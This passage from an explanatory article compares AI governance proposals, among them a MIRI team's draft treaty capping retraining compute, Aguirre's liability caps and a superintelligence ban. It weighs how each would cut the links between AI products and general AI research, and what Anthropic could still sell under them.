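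Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis spun out of Google in 2021, shows that narrow AI can attract its own investors. Fortune reports that it raised $2.1 billion in one round, and quotes Hassabis as saying that it needs less compute than a laboratory building general AI. But investors have so far put far more into general models. The $2.1 billion is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026.

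### How much would people give up?

Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI tools under human control. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. But Webb assumed developers would keep refining those models, which the MIRI team's limit on retraining would restrict.

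He admits that cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost", but he answers that people can wait until general AI is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is true if the wait is short, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years. General AI would not have saved all of them, but too many would miss out for "almost everyone" to be right.

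### Which links would each rule cut?

The MIRI team's treaty would do most to cut the technical link, because companies could no longer use what they learned from products to train better general models. It would also stop them from spending their earnings on large training runs. They could still buy chips with those earnings to serve customers, and a country that left the treaty could use the chips for training. The draft therefore lets its governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The motive link would survive, since owners would still want more capable models and might campaign to lift the limits.

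Aguirre's proposal mainly targets the motive link by making the most dangerous systems a legal risk for companies and their executives. Companies could still use product revenue and better methods to build more general models below the cap. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave all three links in place until the final step to superintelligence. It would forbid the top rung of Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder without identifying which rung that is.

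A limit on automating research would weaken the strongest technical link between AI products and work on general AI, the use of coding agents to build their successors. But a company could still sell those agents to banks and shops and spend the proceeds on researchers and chips.

### What could Anthropic still sell?

Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from general models, so a halt would affect it more than it would affect Google. Under the draft treaty, Anthropic could keep selling its existing versions of Claude. Sales of these models comfortably covered the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, so they could cover their own costs without frontier research as long as rivals had to stop too. Anthropic would still owe money for the computing it had ordered for future models.

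The company could also keep them up to date. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, the limit on retraining allows:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 170 billion tokens

That is the text of more than a million books, enough to teach the model recent news and new programming languages. The limit would matter more if Anthropic wanted to teach the model new skills through long reinforcement learning. As drafted, the limit applies to each run, so a company might try several runs in a row, but inspectors could refuse to approve them.

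Under the three-property rule, Anthropic might have to sell weaker or more specialised models until it could guarantee the safety of Claude Code. Aguirre expects companies to respond to the caps by making small models better and more specialised, and he thinks start-ups would have more room to compete. That could be good for the industry, but Anthropic would lose the advantage of one model that can do many jobs.
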